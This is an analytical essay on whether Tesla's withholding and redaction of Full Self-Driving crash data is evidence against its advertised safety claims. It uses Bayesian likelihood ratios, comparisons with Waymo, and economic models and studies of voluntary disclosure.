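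Tesla also reports on its dashboard no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in 793,000 miles of testing by its engineers in Europe. At the North American rate for manual driving, one would expect only 0.4 major collisions from any cause over that distance.

A regulator with access to the dashboard can see a ratio of about two, whereas Tesla advertises a ratio of seven. This may be part of what the Norwegian authority meant. Tesla nevertheless used its advertised figures with regulators. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) found that it had presented its self-published statistics in Sweden and the Netherlands.

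### Estimates by outsiders

Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, made the best-known attempt to correct the old Autopilot statistics. By Tesla's figures, cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than cars using only active safety features. After Goodall adjusted for his estimate of how much more of the Autopilot driving took place on freeways, the difference fell to 10%. He also estimated that adjusting for the age of Tesla's drivers would raise the reported crash rates by 11%, which matters for comparisons with the general public. He could not make that comparison directly because Tesla did not make clear in its reports how severe a crash had to be to count.

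His result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns a simpler product and older software. It makes the new dashboard look better, since matching the roads removed most of Autopilot's apparent advantage, while FSD keeps a ratio of about two.

Benedetti's threefold ratio is the most useful newer outside estimate, but it adjusts only for crash type and combines Autopilot with FSD. He warned Reuters that the ratio does not mean FSD is three times safer than the average driver. No independent researcher appears to have published an estimate for FSD alone that adjusts for roads, drivers and vehicle age.

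Koopman also points to Insurance Institute for Highway Safety data in which Teslas' losses for injury claims are unremarkable. One might expect lower losses if Teslas were many times safer, but the data cover driving both with and without FSD. FSD accounts for only about 7% of the miles in the dashboard, so even a perfect FSD would barely lower the losses.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo also advertises a large safety advantage, but outsiders can examine much more of the evidence for it. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, a ratio of about 5.5 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). Earlier that year, Fortune reported reductions of 80% for injury crashes and 91% for crashes with serious injuries.

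Waymo matches its crash data to comparable human driving more carefully than Tesla does. It uses human crash rates from the cities where its taxis operate, adjusts for the roads and neighborhoods they drive in, and compares its airbag-deployment crashes with human crashes of the same kind. According to Reuters, it also works with outside researchers, publishes in peer-reviewed journals and lists the weaknesses of its data. Its taxis have no driver who could use the system only on easier roads or take over just before a crash.

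Outsiders can check Waymo's result using the miles it publishes, such as 6.34 million in Austin through September 2025, and the crashes in NHTSA's file. The crash narratives are public, so readers can judge whether Waymo classified each crash sensibly, and they can try a different human benchmark.

That is not independent verification, because Waymo counts its own miles and NHTSA does not require anyone to audit them. The senators made this point about the whole industry, citing David Zipper's January 2026 Bloomberg article, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Waymo's human benchmark still includes old cars and drunk drivers, so beating it does not show that the software drives more safely than a sober person in a new car.

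There is even less evidence on deaths. Average American driving would produce only about three deaths in Waymo's 270 million miles, too few to tell whether Waymo's death rate is half the human rate or equal to it. Tesla's customers have driven many times as far on FSD, so Tesla could say more about deaths than Waymo can if it published its data on them.

### The data an outsider would need

Tesla has already published miles and collisions by type of road for 2025. To test its advertised claim, a researcher would also need:

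- miles and crashes with FSD on, for each month, software version and hardware version, split by road, weather and time of day
- the same figures for manual driving in the same cars, by owners who also use FSD
- the time between FSD's last activity and each impact, and whether the driver or the software ended it
- the outcome of each crash in terms that federal data also use, namely whose airbags fired, whether any vehicle needed a tow, and who was injured or killed
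- the crashes Tesla learned about from claims, lawsuits or police rather than from the car
- driver interventions, with the number that Tesla's engineers judged necessary to avoid a crash
- the ages of the drivers in each group

Tesla could release nearly all of this data as totals, without identifying drivers or publishing crash narratives. NHTSA already has some of it. Data on manual driving by FSD owners is probably the most valuable, because comparing it with their FSD driving would remove most differences between cars and between people. The comparison would still be affected by drivers choosing when to switch the system on.

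Tesla could also solve that with an experiment. It could give FSD free for two months to a million randomly chosen owners who do not have it, then compare all their crashes with those of a million similar owners who did not get the offer, regardless of who or what was driving. Suppose each car covers 1,000 miles a month and has one major collision per two million miles without FSD. The group not offered FSD would have about 1,000 collisions. If the other group used FSD for 30% of its miles and FSD halved the risk on those miles, that group would have about 850. The gap of 150 is more than three times what chance would usually produce.

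## When silence counts as evidence

Tesla has published no such experiment, and much of the data on that list remains private. When Tesla was claiming 4.5 billion miles of driving on FSD, it had announced how many times better FSD had become, measured in miles between disengagements (the moments when FSD switches off or the driver takes over), but had never published the actual mileage between disengagements. Electrek wrote that some people would see this as a "red flag". They would be right only if a company with good figures would probably have published them.

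### The likelihood ratio

Withholding crash data is evidence of danger only to the extent that a company with a dangerous system is more likely to withhold than a company with a safe one. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a company withholds if its system is dangerous, divided by the probability that it withholds if its system is safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the odds of danger before learning of the withholding by this ratio to get the odds afterward.

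Suppose 90% of companies with dangerous systems would withhold their data, and 45% of companies with safe ones would. The ratio is two, so withholding doubles the odds of danger. Someone who had put those odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, should now put them at 1 to 2, or 33%. If 90% of both kinds of company would withhold, the ratio is one and the silence should not change anyone's estimate.

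The ratio also has an upper limit, because no company can be more than 100% likely to withhold its data. If half of the companies with safe systems would withhold theirs, silence can at most double the odds that a company's system is dangerous. A ratio of ten would require at least nine in ten companies with safe systems to publish.

### Arguing from ignorance

Critics argue from ignorance if they conclude that FSD is dangerous because Tesla has not proved it safe, and defenders make the same mistake if they conclude that it is safe because nobody has proved it dangerous. Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* gives the example of Senator Joseph McCarthy, who held it against a government employee that nothing in the files disproved his Communist connections, even though an innocent person's file would probably have contained no such disproof either.

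Such arguments can be reasonable. *Arguments from Ignorance* (Walton, 1995) collects everyday cases in which people use them properly. If a railway timetable does not list Oxford, we can infer that the train does not stop there, because timetables list every stop. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) uses this example to explain epistemic closure, the degree to which a source can be trusted to contain everything relevant. Closure can be partial. Someone who has searched the whole house for a red sock can be surer that it is lost than someone who has looked only in the drawer and the washing machine.

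Historians face a similar problem when a writer doesn't mention an event. In *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, Milstead explains the philosopher Timothy McGrew's model of this problem. It assumes the event happened and estimates the chance that the writer would have noticed it, the chance that they would then have recorded it, and the chance that the record would have survived and reached us. Multiplying the three gives a rough chance that we would have heard of the event. If each is 0.9, a historian who began undecided should end up 79% confident that the event never happened. If each is 0.67, that confidence should be below 60%. The argument can therefore be weak even when every step is more likely than not.

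Electrek's suspicion about the fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, failed at the last of these steps because Tesla's report had not yet reached the public file.

McGrew's questions also apply to good news. If FSD is as safe as Tesla advertises, Tesla would almost certainly have the data to show it (say, a probability of 0.95), and anything it released would almost certainly reach the public (say, 0.98). The main uncertainty is whether Tesla would choose to release the data. If the chance of that is 0.75, the public would see the proof about 70% of the time, so its absence counts heavily against the claim. With a chance of only 0.2, the public would see it less than 20% of the time, and its absence would be weak evidence.

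Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, asked what makes people treat a refusal to speak as an admission. In their model, silence is informative when the source knows the answer, wants the audience to believe a particular answer, and would face consequences for lying. They had 325 people read about a politician who ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Readers drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament, and when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than in the street. The readers' average answers for each version of the story were very close to the model's predictions.

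Tesla easily meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third at least in its reports to NHTSA, where false statements can bring penalties. But a source in this model keeps quiet only because it doesn't know the answer or doesn't want to lie. A carmaker can have other reasons, such as keeping information from rivals, so applying the model directly to Tesla would make its silence look more incriminating than it is.

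### Three possibilities

FSD could be safer than human driving but far less safe than advertised. Most arguments about Tesla's silence leave out this possibility and compare only a safe system with a dangerous one. The following example includes it, and all the inputs are illustrative. "Withholds" means that the company does not publish the data needed to check its claim.

| | As safe as advertised | Safer than human driving, but less than advertised | More dangerous than human driving |
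|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the company withholds | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The two multiplied | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.285 |
| Probability after it withholds | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.745, gives the last row. The advertised claim loses 60% of its probability, while the probability of danger rises only from 30% to 38%. Someone who accepts these inputs should largely stop believing the advertisement but still think there is a 62% chance that the system is safer than human driving.

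Withholding supports the two conclusions to different degrees because of the company in the middle column. Its product is good, but its data would contradict its advertising, so it has nearly as much reason to withhold as a company whose product is dangerous. The likelihood ratio between those two companies is 0.95 divided by 0.8, or about 1.2, so withholding is only very weak evidence that the product is dangerous.

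Publishing would have been far more informative than withholding, because companies in this example withhold about three-quarters of the time. With the same inputs, the decision to publish would raise the probability that the advertised claim is true to 55% and cut the probability that the system is dangerous to 6%, before anyone had read the data.

### Which input matters most

The results depend on guesses, and some of the guesses matter much more than others. Each row below makes one change to the example.

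| Change | As advertised | Safer, but less than advertised | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| A company as safe as advertised withholds with probability 0.8, not 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| The company in the middle withholds with probability 0.4, not 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| A company with a dangerous system withholds with probability 0.8, not 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
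| Beforehand, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Beforehand, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.68 |

After learning that Tesla withheld the data, people's views on whether the cars are dangerous still depend mostly on what they believed before. Someone who put the chance of danger at 10% would raise it to 15%, and someone who put it at 60% would raise it to 68%. The two would still disagree about as much as before, and only evidence about how the cars drive could bring their estimates closer.

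The probability of danger depends most on how often the company in the middle withholds its data. If such companies usually published, silence would make danger slightly more likely than not. Silence alone would raise the probability of danger from 30% to above 50% only if companies whose systems are safer than human driving withheld less than about 41% of the time. In the original example, they withhold 66% of the time.

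How much withholding weakens Tesla's advertised claim depends on how often a company with data as good as Tesla advertises would withhold it anyway. If the probability is 0.8, withholding barely weakens the claim. Whether it is that high depends on companies' incentives, which nobody can determine from the redactions.

Tesla's specific claim of seven times fewer collisions also faces a more direct objection. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, show that the lack of a good argument for a claim can, under certain conditions, be a good argument against it. That reasoning applies here because Tesla has the data, the statisticians and a strong commercial motive to make a good case for its figure, yet the best case it has made supports about two times fewer collisions. But this objection partly overlaps with the one about Tesla's bad baseline, so a reader who already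 trusts the claim less because of the baseline should be careful not to count the same flaw twice.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to judging missing evidence by probabilities alone. Scientists who study the distant past often draw conclusions from failing to find evidence, even though they had little reason to expect to find it. Brewer thinks this is justified because it gives them further hypotheses to investigate. Suspicion of Tesla can likewise prompt useful investigation. Electrek's suspicion led it to match redacted reports with crashes in the local news, and those matches are better evidence than the redactions.

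### Redacting everything

*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) examines a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog doesn't bark while someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the visitor, since it would have barked at a stranger. He could not have concluded this from the silence of a dog that never barked at anyone.

Tesla blacks out the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, so it would almost certainly have blacked out any given one whether the software steered the car into a wall or another driver ran a red light. The likelihood ratio for a single crash is therefore practically one, which means the redaction is almost no evidence of what caused that crash.

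Tesla redacts the same fields whatever the car was doing when it crashed, though press reports sometimes treat the redactions as if Tesla had picked out the worst crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported that Tesla's own data showed driver assistance engaged in the Vineland crash, and that Tesla had redacted the report. A car that crosses a median and kills someone with its driver assistance on is a reason to worry about the software, though the driver may have contributed. The redaction is not a further reason to worry. Neither are the redactions in the reports Popa described, which covered two Teslas that stopped in freeway lanes.

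Tesla made one decision to withhold and applied it to every report, so its thousands of redactions count as one piece of evidence. In the three-way example, withholding multiplies the odds of danger by about 1.4, and that factor applies only once. Applying it separately to just ten redacted reports would wrongly raise the odds about fortyfold.

The age of the policy further weakens the inference. According to Electrek, the 99.9% redaction rate holds for every year of crashes since 2019. Tesla has replaced its software many times since then without changing how much it redacts, so it evidently does not base the decision on how the latest version performs. However, Tesla makes the choice again each time it files, and it could have dropped the policy once its data became good enough to be worth showing.

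Tesla also applied the policy to its taxis until May 2026. It covered both a report of a pedicab clipping the mirror of a stopped taxi and a report of a remote operator driving a taxi up a curb into a metal fence. Electrek had suspected that many of the crashes were other drivers' fault, and called the secrecy "a self-inflicted wound". For most of a year, Tesla hid much information that would have helped it. This is one company and a small number of crashes, but it is direct evidence that Tesla withholds harmless material too, and it supports a number closer to 0.8 than to 0.4 for the company in the middle.

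### Publishing the flattering part

Tesla cannot say it withholds crash data out of a habit of keeping all safety data private, because it publishes many favorable figures. It advertises the distance between major collisions and the total miles driven on FSD, which passed 10 billion in May 2026, according to The Next Web.

Harris and colleagues studied how this kind of selective good news can backfire. They asked 95 students to rate whether a fictional applicant named James should be admitted to study mathematics. Some then read a reference from his mathematics teacher that praised only his punctuality and his efforts to look smart, and their ratings fell. The same words from a tutor who met James once a term had no reliable effect. When the teacher first praised his mathematics at length, adding the remark about punctuality raised the ratings slightly.

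Punctuality is a good quality, so the ratings fell because of what the teacher left out. A mathematics teacher knows whether James is good at mathematics and would like to say so if he is, but the tutor might not know.

Tesla is in the teacher's position on at least two subjects, deaths in FSD crashes and disengagements. Koopman is confident that Tesla roughly knows the number of deaths. On disengagements, Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had cited a crowd-sourced tracker of FSD trips as proof of progress while refusing to share the company's own data. He evidently doesn't object to the public judging FSD by such figures when they come from outside Tesla.

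Suppose a company like Tesla would publish a figure 70% of the time if it was flattering and 10% of the time if it was not. It would then withhold 30% of flattering figures and 90% of unflattering ones, so silence would favor an unflattering figure by a likelihood ratio of three. That is much stronger evidence than the redactions can provide.

But Tesla might withhold a figure that is unflattering even if it doesn't show that FSD is dangerous. At the national rate, 10 billion miles would produce somewhat more than 100 deaths. If there were 50 deaths on FSD over that distance, the rate would be roughly half the national one, which would be remarkable for a consumer product. Tesla might still prefer not to publish that figure, because it would look poor beside an advertisement claiming seven times fewer collisions.

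A tenfold improvement in disengagements could mean going from 20 miles between them to 200, or from 2,000 to 20,000. A company with the second record would have more to gain from publishing the actual numbers, so publishing only the multiple suggests a record closer to the first. Such a record would be evidence that FSD isn't ready to drive unsupervised. It would be much weaker evidence about FSD's safety with an attentive driver, who could take over every 200 miles and never have a crash.

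The students who had read strong praise first did not hold the later remark against James. Similarly, critics can no longer fault Tesla for withholding collisions and miles, because its European dashboard now reports both, though it still does not report deaths or disengagements.

Tesla has also become selective, releasing crash narratives for its taxis but not for customers' cars. If it released the taxi reports because they were mild, the withheld ones are more likely to be worse. But Tesla may have released them because every competing taxi company already published its narratives and Tesla's secrecy stood out. It also had only 17 old taxi reports to refile, compared with thousands for customers' cars. The selective release justifies somewhat more suspicion than the blanket policy did, but probably not much more.

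### What other companies' openness adds

General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Anyone who concludes from this that honest carmakers publish, and that Tesla must therefore have something to hide, is lowering the chance, in the example, that a company with a decent system would withhold.

The four carmakers are weak evidence about that chance because they have so few reported crashes that they risk little by disclosing them. Ford's openness would be much more informative if Ford had thousands of reports and had told its customers that its system was seven times safer than their own driving.

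Waymo is a better comparison, because it publishes its narratives despite filing many reports and advertising a large safety advantage. Waymo appears to have very good data, so its behavior supports the guess that companies in the first column, whose systems are about as safe as they advertise, seldom withhold. That makes Tesla's withholding evidence against its advertised claim. Waymo's example does little to show that FSD is dangerous, because that depends on whether companies with middling data withhold too, and Waymo is not one of them.

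There is no obvious example of a company with middling data, a huge fleet and extravagant advertising that chose to publish everything. The most important number for judging danger therefore has the least evidence behind it.

### What NHTSA sees and what nobody sees

NHTSA still reads the narratives redacted from the public versions, so a company trying to hide a lethal defect would gain much less from redacting its reports than from never filing them. Redaction is therefore weaker evidence of a defect than a deliberately missing report would be.

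NHTSA's behavior is evidence too. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the agency, having read the narratives, would by now have sought a recall in its current FSD investigations if the system were more dangerous than human driving, and a 5% chance if it were not. The absence of such a recall would then lower the probability of danger in the three-way example from 38% to 28%, slightly below where it started.

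Forty percent is probably too generous. NHTSA works slowly, and it has escalated its poor-visibility case. It also lacks routine mileage figures, and it began auditing Tesla because many reports had arrived months after the crashes. Still, it is reasonable to make some allowance for what the agency has read, and critics who argue from the redactions alone usually make none.

That allowance does not apply to data that no regulator has examined. If Tesla has figures on interventions or deaths that it has shown to nobody outside the company, no outsider has had a chance to object to them, and withholding them could keep a problem secret. NHTSA has demanded some data of this kind in its investigation of traffic violations, so regulators may have seen more of it than the public record suggests.

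Injuries are different, because in many cases Tesla may not know how badly people were hurt. When it doesn't know, its silence is not evidence about the injuries, though one can still ask why it did not try to find out.

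## Whether a company with good data would publish it

How suspicious people should be of Tesla's silence depends largely on how often companies with decent data withhold it. In 1981 two economists published an argument, now known as unraveling, that implies such companies never do. The argument fails for Tesla in several ways, which help explain what kind of company stays silent.

### How silence unravels

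Imagine five carmakers, A to E, that each sell a driver-assistance package. Buyers who knew how good each package was would pay $10,000 for A's, $8,000 for B's, $6,000 for C's, $4,000 for D's and $2,000 for E's. Buyers can't tell the packages apart, but each company can prove its quality at no cost by publishing its data. If all five keep quiet, buyers pay each of them the average, $6,000. A can then gain $4,000 per sale by publishing. That lowers the average for the other four to $5,000, so B gains by publishing too.

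| Still silent | What buyers pay a silent company | What the best of them gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| B, C, D, E | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| C, D, E | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| D, E | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| E | $2,000 | Nothing |

At the start, C would have accepted being judged as average. It publishes only because the average among the silent companies falls once A and B publish. By the end only E is silent, and buyers know its data are the worst.

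*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that the argument also works for a single seller with no competitors. In the paper's example, a seller offers boxes that could each hold from zero to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six on the label, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the label gives no number, they should expect an empty box. A seller who understands this will print the true number.

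Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. If buyers can tell when he is withholding something, they assume it is very unfavorable, so he does best by disclosing everything.

Taken literally, the argument would mean that FSD is about as bad as a driver-assistance system can be. That isn't believable, because Teslas on FSD have about half as many major collisions per mile as manually driven Teslas on similar roads. So at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong for Tesla.

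### Tesla and the assumptions

The company has to know how good its product is, and buyers have to know that the company has this information. Tesla meets this condition for miles and collisions, since it publishes totals of both. It may not meet the condition for injuries, which its cars cannot detect.

Buyers also have to be able to check what the company tells them. In Grossman's example, anyone who opens a box can count the apples, but a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor is too vague to verify. Tesla's claim of seven times fewer collisions is more precise, but owners cannot check it from experience. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 450 years to cover the 5.5 million miles that FSD averages between major collisions. If Tesla published more data from its own servers, skeptics could still doubt the data, so even a company with excellent figures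 would gain less from publishing than Grossman's apple seller does.

Grossman argues that sellers who cannot easily prove quality can offer a warranty instead, and that buyers should suspect a car seller who won't fully cover breakdowns. Tesla could promise to pay for every crash on FSD. However, Grossman's main proof assumes that buyers cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, and the driver of a Level 2 car can affect the chance of a crash. Some drivers would watch the road less if Tesla were paying. The lack of such a promise is therefore very weak evidence about how safe FSD is.

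Publishing has to be free, which is nearly true of mileage totals and less true of crash narratives. Finally, buyers have to notice the silence and draw the skeptical conclusion. I doubt that many do

Few car shoppers will ever open NHTSA's crash file, and Tesla's sales pages give them a much more favorable number.

### When publishing has a cost

If publishing costs something, some companies with decent data stay silent too. Boyan Jovanovic added such a cost to the argument in 1982, as did Robert Verrecchia in 1983. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a simple derivation.

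Measure quality by what informed buyers would pay, and suppose that it is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Publishing costs c in the same units. Let T be the quality of a company that does equally well either way. If it publishes, buyers pay it T and it keeps T − c. If it stays silent, buyers pay it the average quality of the silent companies. Those companies run from 0 to T, so their average is T/2. The two options are equal when

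T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

Only companies worth more than 2c, twice the cost of publishing, publish their data. At a cost of 0.1, the worst 20% of companies stay silent. At 0.3, the worst 60% do, including a company worth 0.55, which is better than most of the market. Buyers value that company at only 0.3, the average for silent companies, but if it published, it would have 0.25 left after the cost. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no company gains by publishing.

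Smith mentions a common criticism of this model, that it assumes the cost of publishing is the same for every company. Some real costs are like that, such as the staff time needed to prepare the data. Others, such as lawsuits over crashes that the software caused, fall mostly on companies with bad data, so they give a company with good data much less reason to stay silent.

The cost of disclosure also affects whether governments should require it. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that companies already disclose more than is best for society, and found no support for making disclosure mandatory. But he warned that this conclusion seemed to depend on his assumption that companies cannot misrepresent their quality. That assumption fits Tesla's market poorly, because Tesla can advertise a ratio of seven when its best public evidence supports about two.

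### When the company may not have the data

Ronald Dye's 1985 model drops a different assumption, that outsiders know whether a company has data. Publishing is free in this model, but some companies have no data and cannot prove that they have none. A company with bad data can therefore withhold it and be mistaken for one of them.

Suppose that a quarter of companies have no data, and that quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under Smith's condition, the worst third of the companies with data stay silent. They make up a quarter of all companies, so half of the silent companies are withholding data and half have none. Average quality is about 0.17 among those withholding data and 0.5 among those with none, so buyers value a silent company at 0.33. A company with data publishes if its quality is higher than that.

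Even a little doubt about whether a company has data lets some companies with bad data withhold it. If only 1% of companies lack data, the worst 9% of the others can still stay silent.

Smith suggests using the cost model where managers clearly have the information and Dye's where investors can't be sure they do. By that rule, the cost model better explains Tesla's silence about miles and collisions, while Dye's fits its silence about injuries. Dye's model may also explain why a company might not try very hard to learn how badly people were hurt. If everyone knew it had the answer, investors could no longer attribute its silence to not knowing.

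### When buyers are too trusting

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the last assumption with an experiment. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, but many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders seemed to understand this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average.

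Car buyers get very little feedback of this kind. They may buy a car every few years, and they never find out what the withheld figure was.

Advertising makes the problem worse. In the original argument, a silent company risks being thought the worst. But if it advertises that it is the best and some buyers believe it, publishing merely good data would lower their opinion of it. The table below adds this effect to the earlier models, again with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1. It assumes that everyone believes published data and that a company cares about the average price buyers would pay.

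| Change to the original argument | Which companies with data stay silent |
|---|---|
| None | Only the very worst |
| Publishing costs 0.1 | Worst 20% |
| A quarter of companies have no data | Worst third |
| A quarter of buyers treat silence as average quality | Worst 20% |
| A quarter of buyers believe advertisements for the best possible quality | Worst 40% |
| Publishing costs 0.1, and a quarter of buyers believe the advertisements | Worst 56% |

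In the last row, an average company doesn't publish. The inputs are invented, but they show how easily a company with a good product could prefer not to publish. The best companies publish in every row, so withholding data is still evidence mainly against Tesla's advertised ratio.

Tesla does publish some figures. Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts, and found that the salesman then reports the most favorable ones. Buyers should assume that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one reported. Even a salesman with an excellent product leaves facts out in this version, so omissions alone don't show that a product is bad. This is a fair defense of a sales page with only a few numbers, but it works less well for Tesla's dashboard for European regulators, who can take in as many figures as Tesla is willing to give them.

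### Salad dressing, restaurants and redacted contracts

Evidence from real markets suggests that unraveling happens but often stops partway. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used nutrition labels and supermarket scanner data to study salad dressings before and after a US law required the labels. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not, so a shopper could infer that an unlabeled dressing was not low in fat.

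Shoppers could not infer that an unlabeled dressing was among the fattiest, because unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat content. Mathios also found that the fattiest dressings lost significant sales once they had to carry labels, which suggests that shoppers had not been suspicious enough of them. Labels were cheap and credible, so this market suited the theory far better than Tesla's does, yet many middling products still went unlabeled.

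Restaurants in Los Angeles County came closer to full unraveling. In January 1998, two months after a television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, the county began issuing hygiene grade cards. Some cities required restaurants to display the cards, while others left display voluntary for months. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, analyzed inspections and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%, and that the effect was only slightly different where display was voluntary. They cautioned that restaurants with a choice may have expected display to become mandatory soon.

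The county had inspected restaurants for years before this, but their scores had not affected their revenue. With the cards, an A brought a restaurant about 5% more revenue than a B. A good score apparently became worth much more once customers could see it in a standard official format. No such format exists for crash rates with driver assistance, so a carmaker with a good record has no equally simple way to prove it.

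Jin and Leslie's best-known result was that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result did not hold up with better data and methods. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California in the years before the cards, and Ho and colleagues found the same sharp drop in admissions in 1998 in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their comparison with the rest of California, but agreed that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. The evidence that the cards made people healthier is therefore weak, but the dispute does not concern whether restaurants will display a grade voluntarily.

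Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, were less forthcoming. The county introduced voluntary grades from A to D in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade posted online. The paper's subtitle mentions "countersignaling", in which a company with a strong reputation stays silent because it has no need to prove itself. This is unlikely to explain why Tesla withholds its data, because Tesla constantly advertises its safety.

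The closest parallel to Tesla's redactions is in company contracts. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can ask to black out parts that would harm them if made public. Bao, Kim and Su (2022), in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, concluded that managers also use these requests to hide bad news. The study used unexplained short selling, in which investors bet that a share price will fall, as a sign of bad news that managers were withholding.

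Bao and colleagues found that companies with more unexplained short selling made more requests. The link was stronger where more of executives' pay was tied to the share price, where lawsuits were less likely, and where outside monitoring was weaker. When companies with a lot of unexplained short selling made requests, they also tended to perform worse afterward.

This is evidence that companies use confidentiality rules to hide problems, and it makes Tesla's redactions somewhat more suspicious than theory alone would. But the evidence shows a tendency across many companies, some of which surely had trade secrets to protect. It also reflects differences in how much companies redact, whereas Tesla has redacted nearly every driver-assistance narrative since it began filing the reports in 2021, in good years and bad.

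Companies also redact more when redacting is easier. Since April 2019 they have not needed the SEC's advance approval to redact filings, and *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* found that redactions became more frequent after the change. NHTSA has routinely granted Tesla's requests for confidentiality, so Tesla has had little reason to limit them to sensitive information.

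### What publishing could cost Tesla

A carmaker with good data could still give four respectable reasons for withholding it: lawyers could use it in lawsuits, rivals could learn from it, the press could misread it, and it could compromise customers' privacy. How strongly each reason applies depends heavily on the kind of data.

A company that publishes crash narratives has serious reason to worry about lawsuits. Someone suing over a crash can already ask a court to order Tesla to produce records, but public narratives would help lawyers find similar crashes and show a pattern. This would hurt a company much more if its software had caused many of the crashes. If other drivers had caused most of them, the narratives would often help its defense. Mileage totals would do little for someone suing over a single crash, though they could help a customer who claims Tesla's advertising was misleading.

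Rivals might learn something from detailed logs, and perhaps from mileage for each software version. Smith explains that a company has reason to hide good news that would encourage competitors to enter its market or expand. That could apply to a carmaker that had privately discovered how well cameras and software can drive. But Tesla already publicly claims that FSD is several times safer than a human driver, and it advertises the total distance FSD has driven.

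The press does misread crash data, but publishing mileage would make that less likely. Crash narratives can cause misunderstandings, but they can also correct some.

Privacy is a reasonable objection to releasing location histories or video. It is a weaker objection to releasing crash narratives, because a company can leave out names and other identifying details, and several carmakers already publish their narratives. It doesn't apply to a national total of miles and collisions, which doesn't identify anyone.

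| Possible cost | Crash narratives | Mileage totals | Confidential outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Substantial, especially if the software was at fault | Small, unless they contradict the advertising | Some, if the auditor finds a defect |
| Rivals | Small | Very small, but larger if split by software version | Very small if the auditor keeps the logs secret |
| Misreading by the press | Mixed | Publishing would reduce it | Small |
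| Customers' privacy | Manageable | None | Manageable by contract |

None of these is a good reason to withhold mileage totals, and Tesla has already released miles and collisions by road type for most of 2025. It could update those figures every month at very little cost.

A fifth reason to withhold the data, which no company would give publicly, is that it might contradict the company's advertising. This risk applies to totals as much as to narratives. Tesla created the risk itself and could remove it by advertising a smaller number.

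### A confidential audit

Tesla could prove much more without publishing its raw data. It could give its logs to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement and let the auditor publish a few figures, such as collisions per million miles on each type of road, with FSD on and off. The auditor would also need records from other sources, such as police reports and insurance claims, to check whether any crashes were missing. The public would get independently checked crash rates, and Tesla would avoid most of the drawbacks of publishing its logs, since rivals would not see them.

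RDW's audit of the data in Tesla's European dashboard is a partial precedent. Tesla does not appear to have arranged a similar public audit of the ratio it advertises to Americans.

An audit would carry some legal risk. If the auditor found a safety defect, Tesla would have to report it to NHTSA and recall the cars, and people suing the company might obtain the findings. But that risk is small for a company confident in its product, so it is a weak excuse for one that claims its system is seven times safer than human drivers.

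Tesla would have to agree to publication before the auditor began. Otherwise it could commission audits privately and release only the flattering ones. Outsiders then couldn't tell whether a silent company had a bad audit or none at all, as in Dye's model. Tesla also shouldn't be free to choose the baseline, since most of its advertised ratio comes from that choice.

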